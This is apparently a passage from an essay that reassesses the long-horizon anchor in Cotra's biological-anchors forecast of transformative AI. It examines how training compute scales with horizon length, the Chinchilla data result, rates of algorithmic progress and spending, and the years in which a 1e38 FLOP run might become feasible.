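The way companies train their models also gave defenders some support. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* points out that AI companies were paying for special training environments to teach models how to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, which would be a waste of money if models were about to learn such skills on the job. But companies might still pay for this training to earn revenue in the meantime, and the essay came out before the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores.

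Cotra's 2022 argument suggests that none of this may matter much. If AI systems can automate AI research while they are still slow to learn other professions, they can look for ways to train a fast learner with less compute. The long-horizon anchor could then be right about how much compute such a learner would have needed with 2020 methods, even though developers would no longer need that much.

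A defender of the long-horizon anchor can reply that AI research also has slow feedback. According to Redwood Research, most research at AI companies in early 2026 needed either expensive experiments or good judgement about which ideas to pursue, and models had improved more slowly at judgement than at carrying out tasks. An AI setup that had done months' worth of software work made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress on one research problem that depended on good ideas. At the time, Cotra put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2026 at about 10%, and thought it was much more likely within three to five years.

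## Whether the cost estimate has held up

Even if a transformative model needs training samples that last a year, the long-horizon anchor's estimate of the computation required could still be wrong. Cotra assumed that doubling the effective horizon length doubles the training computation. An early reader of her draft asked where that assumption came from, since computation could also grow more slowly than the horizon, or exponentially with it. Cotra agreed that the question was very important and said it had implicitly led her to put more weight both on short horizons and on the possibility that none of her anchors was high enough. She did expect computation to grow in proportion to the horizon in clean artificial cases. For example, inserting a blank frame after every frame of an Atari game should double the computation needed for training.

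### A test with handwritten digits

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested the assumption in a similarly artificial case by using reinforcement learning to train small networks to label handwritten digits. At each step the network was given a random digit and immediately received a reward of 1 for the right label or 0 for a wrong one. A guess had no effect on later digits, so the best way to learn was to judge each guess only by its own reward.

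The researchers then lengthened the horizon by making the training algorithm credit each guess with later rewards too. A discount rate, γ, set how quickly the weight on those rewards shrank with each step. For a horizon of h steps, they used γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1). With h = 1, γ is 0 and only the immediate reward counts. With h = 256, the longest horizon they tried, γ is about 0.992, and a reward 100 steps later counts nearly half as much as an immediate one. The extra credit only added noise, because a guess had no effect on later rewards.

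Training on more samples averages out noise, and doubling the variance doubles the number of samples needed. Hilton and colleagues showed that part of the variance comes from the task itself and part from the misplaced credit, and that only the second part grows with the horizon h. The number of samples needed should therefore be A + B × h, where A and B are constants. They counted the samples each network needed to get 99% of its training digits right, and the results followed this pattern closely. The fit was worse for larger networks and short horizons. At the shortest horizons, the number of samples fell as the horizon grew, and the researchers suspected that poorly tuned settings were the cause.

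The fixed part makes a large difference. Suppose A is 990,000 and B is 10,000, so that a horizon of one step takes a million samples. A horizon of 100 steps would then take 1.99 million samples, compared with 100 million if the number of samples were strictly proportional to the horizon. A horizon of 10,000 steps would take about 101 million instead of 10 billion. At that length, the number of samples grows roughly in proportion to the horizon, but it stays about 100 times below the proportional estimate because only 1% of the original million samples depended on the horizon.

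Whether 1e38 FLOP is too high for this reason depends on K, the constant that sets the number of samples. If K reflects short tasks such as predicting text, multiplying all of those samples by a year probably overstates the compute needed. Hilton and colleagues couldn't say how large the fixed part is in realistic tasks.

Their digit task also leaves out much of what makes long tasks hard. The network got a reward at every step and never had to explore. If a reward comes only after a whole chain of correct actions, a model that gets each step right half the time will complete ten steps about once in 1,000 attempts, and 20 steps about once in a million. The training needed then grows exponentially with the length of the chain, unless the developer starts with short chains, as Motwani and colleagues did. The longest horizon in the digit task was also only 256 times the shortest, while a year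 is 32 million times as long as a second.

### Evidence from other tasks

Hilton and colleagues also trained models on several simple video games and a one-against-one version of Dota 2. They found the same kind of relationship between model size and training computation as in language modelling, with exponents in a similar range, which gives some support to using one formula for both. The multiplier varied far more than the exponents. To use computation efficiently, a model had to train about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2 than a model of the same size on the digits with a horizon of one. The researchers thought Dota 2's longer horizon was a plausible explanation.

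Later work casts doubt on the assumption that training computation grows in strict proportion to the horizon. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) considers tasks where a model gets a single score between 0 and 1 for each complete attempt, whatever its length. If the useful part of the training signal does not weaken, the noise grows at most in proportion to the horizon. More noise can mean that the model needs more attempts, whereas Cotra's formula uses a number of samples that does not depend on the horizon. Each attempt is also longer, so in a bad case total computation could grow with the square of the horizon. However, the useful signal grew stronger with the horizon in the paper's control tasks, which would make the increase smaller. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, concludes that there is no universal multiplier that depends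 on the horizon alone.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, gave AI agents tasks with identical rules and reasoning that differed only in how many actions they required. Increasing the number of actions was enough to make training severely unstable. Shortening the horizon removed much of the instability, and models trained that way also coped better with longer versions of the tasks. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) reports similar results for models that learn from recorded behaviour. Many algorithms stopped improving well short of the best possible performance, even with up to 1,000 times the usual amount of data, and techniques that shortened the horizon helped substantially.

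Under Cotra's formula, enough extra data always makes up for a longer horizon. These results suggest that extra data may not be enough if the training method is poor, and that developers may need much less data than the formula implies if the method is good. It is still reasonable to assume as a first guess that training compute grows in proportion to horizon length, but the true requirement could be orders of magnitude higher or lower.

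### Whether anyone can measure a horizon

Another early reader found the units confusing, because Cotra defines the effective horizon length as an amount of data but uses subjective seconds per sample in the formula. The units are consistent, because a subjective second stands for a fixed amount of data. But nobody can yet use the definition to measure the horizon length in practice, because that would require making small changes to a transformative model, and none exists.

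Pablo Villalobos of Epoch AI tentatively concluded that horizon length cannot be used in practice to predict how much computation transformative AI needs. In *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* and the discussion below it, he considers two ways to estimate horizon length. One is for a company to train many models on the task and fit a curve to the results. Few organisations could do this accurately, and even OpenAI had made mistakes in such experiments. The estimate would also apply only to the training method used.

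Alternatively, the horizon can be estimated from how long feedback takes. This probably gives too high an estimate, because even a company founder learns a lot from quicker feedback, and developers can do most of the training on shorter tasks. Nobody knows how to divide a job like the founder's into shorter feedback loops or how much each loop matters. Villalobos suggested giving each phase of training its own horizon but had not tested the idea.

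He still thought Cotra's approach of spreading probability over short, medium and long horizons was reasonable. He doubted that anyone could improve on it enough to justify the effort, and he leaned towards shorter horizons because researchers had already turned many long tasks into short ones. On this view the long-horizon anchor is a legitimate scenario, but its central value of one year is a guess that researchers cannot yet correct by experiment.

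### How much data a large model needs

Cotra's central estimate is about two samples per parameter. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that language models need considerably more. The usual rule of thumb from their work, known as the Chinchilla result after the model they trained, is 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They also found that developers get the best performance from a fixed amount of computation by increasing parameters and data in equal proportion, which means that α, the exponent in Cotra's formula, is about 1 instead of 0.8. Earlier measurements at OpenAI had implied an α of only about 0.37.

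With 20 samples per parameter, a model with 3e14 parameters needs 6e15 samples. If each sample lasts a year, training takes about 2e39 FLOP, roughly ten times the earlier product. This calculation treats a year-long episode as equivalent to one token, which is a big assumption given how much the training requirements for recognizing digits and playing Dota differed.

Cotra took the Chinchilla result as a reason to expect transformative AI somewhat later. She had set the model's size by comparison with the brain, so more data per parameter meant more computation. A commenter objected that the old training method still worked as well as before, so discovering a better one could only make the expected date earlier.

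Cotra and the commenter disagreed because they held different things fixed. The Chinchilla result increases the computation needed if the model must be about as large as the brain and trained in the most efficient proportions, but reduces it if the model only has to reach a certain level of performance. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that the change in proportions let developers match the old performance with 3.7 times less computation at the scale of 2023. The commenter seems to have the better argument about real dates, because developers care about what a model can do, not how many parameters it has. Cotra's conclusion follows only if brain size is a good guide to how large a transformative model must be.

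The exponent α is still uncertain. The measurements by Hilton and colleagues correspond to values from about 0.25 to 1.5, and they warned against taking the exact numbers literally. In an extrapolation from a billion parameters to 3e14, an error of only 0.1 in α changes the number of samples by a factor of about 3.5.

### Growth in algorithms, chips and spending

For the long-horizon anchor, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the required computation every two years, but would reduce it by at most about four orders of magnitude by 2100, from 1e38 to 1e34 FLOP. At that pace, the reduction would reach its limit in about 27 years.

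Her main evidence was a study of image classifiers. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match AlexNet, a well-known classifier, fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers could work directly on image benchmarks, but nobody could measure progress on a transformative model. She said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the forecast.

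Cotra's largest error was her estimate of algorithmic progress. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year across the forecast as a whole, while Epoch AI later estimated 200%, a threefold improvement. The essay attributes this gap to the fact that matching AlexNet was an easy target with little room left for improvement. She was fairly close on spending and chip prices. Overall, she expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, and the later estimate was 10.7-fold. In 2022 she also concluded that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed, which roughly offsets the tenfold increase from Chinchilla.

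Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had already argued in 2022 that Cotra assumed too slow a rate of algorithmic progress. His best guess was that the compute needed for training halves every 1.3 to 1.6 years. He also thought a transformative model might need only about a third of the brain's computation per second, while Cotra had assumed ten times the brain's. In her formula, that change alone cuts the long-horizon median about 500-fold, to 2e35 FLOP. His full forecast had a median of 2036 instead of about 2052, even though he gave the long-horizon anchor slightly more weight than Cotra did (17% rather than 15%). By December 2023 he considered even that forecast too slow, and his median was 2030 or earlier.

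Most later estimates put algorithmic progress at least as fast as Hobbhahn's did. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three, with halving times between six and eight months. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho's best guess is a tenfold improvement each year, including gains from better data and from the training that follows the initial text-prediction phase. His 80% range is twofold to fiftyfold.

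### When 1e38 FLOP would be within reach

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of used about 5e26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. The long-horizon median, 1e38 FLOP, is 200 billion times larger. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in training compute at fivefold a year. If that growth continued, a 1e38 FLOP run would take place in about 2042. Fourfold growth would move the date to about 2044, and sixfold growth to about 2040.

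That date doesn't account for better algorithms. If they had cut the compute needed for long-horizon training by a factor of three every year since mid-2020, the requirement would have fallen to about 4e35 FLOP by the time Grok 4 came out. If both trends continued, training compute would reach the requirement in about 2033, at around 1e32 FLOP.

However, the trend in compute can't continue until 2042. At about 1e18 FLOP per dollar, close to Cotra's corrected price for 2020, Grok 4's run would have cost roughly $500 million. Epoch AI finds that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. After 16 more years at that rate, one run would cost well over a thousand times the world's annual economic output. Even the 2033 run would cost about $7 trillion.

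The last column of the table gives a more realistic calculation, in which spending on a single run grows at the current rate until it reaches $1 trillion, in about 2031, and then stays there. After that, training compute grows only as chips improve, by 49% a year. The limit is generous, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts all AI capital expenditure at close to $1 trillion per year.

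| Fall in the requirement since mid-2020 | Date if compute keeps growing fivefold a year | Date if one run costs at most $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2042 | 2072 |
| Halves every two years, down to 1e34 FLOP (Cotra's assumption) | 2038 | 2049 |
| Threefold a year, down to 1e34 FLOP | 2036 | 2049 |
| Threefold a year, without limit | 2033 | 2034 |
| Tenfold a year, without limit | 2029 | 2029 |

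Adding a factor of ten for Chinchilla would delay the dates in the middle column by at most a year and a half and the dates in the last column by at most six. Algorithmic progress makes a much bigger difference. With limited spending, the date is 2034 if threefold gains carry over to long-horizon training and continue, and 2072 if none do.

There is good reason to doubt that all the gains carry over. Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed a 3,360-fold improvement in language-model training up to 2023, and attributed a factor of 352 to the switch from an older kind of network, the LSTM, to the transformer. GPT-3 was already a transformer, so Cotra's 2020 starting point includes that switch. The other improvements they counted, including a factor of 3.7 from Chinchilla, multiply to less than tenfold. However, their figures rely on extrapolation from very small models and leave out most of the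 benefit of better data.

Ho suspects that better data accounts for much of the measured progress. Developers have replaced raw web pages with carefully filtered text and with synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. Year-long projects with known outcomes are much harder to collect or generate. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output, also reduces training compute. In one early case, the smaller model kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and used 3% of its training compute. But developers have to train the larger model first, so distillation does little to reduce the compute needed for the first transformative model.

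Long-horizon training could also improve faster than language modelling, because researchers have worked on it less and methods that shorten the horizon already produce large gains. Models get most of their practice on long tasks after the text-prediction phase, and Ho notes that there is too little public data on the compute used in that later phase to establish a trend.
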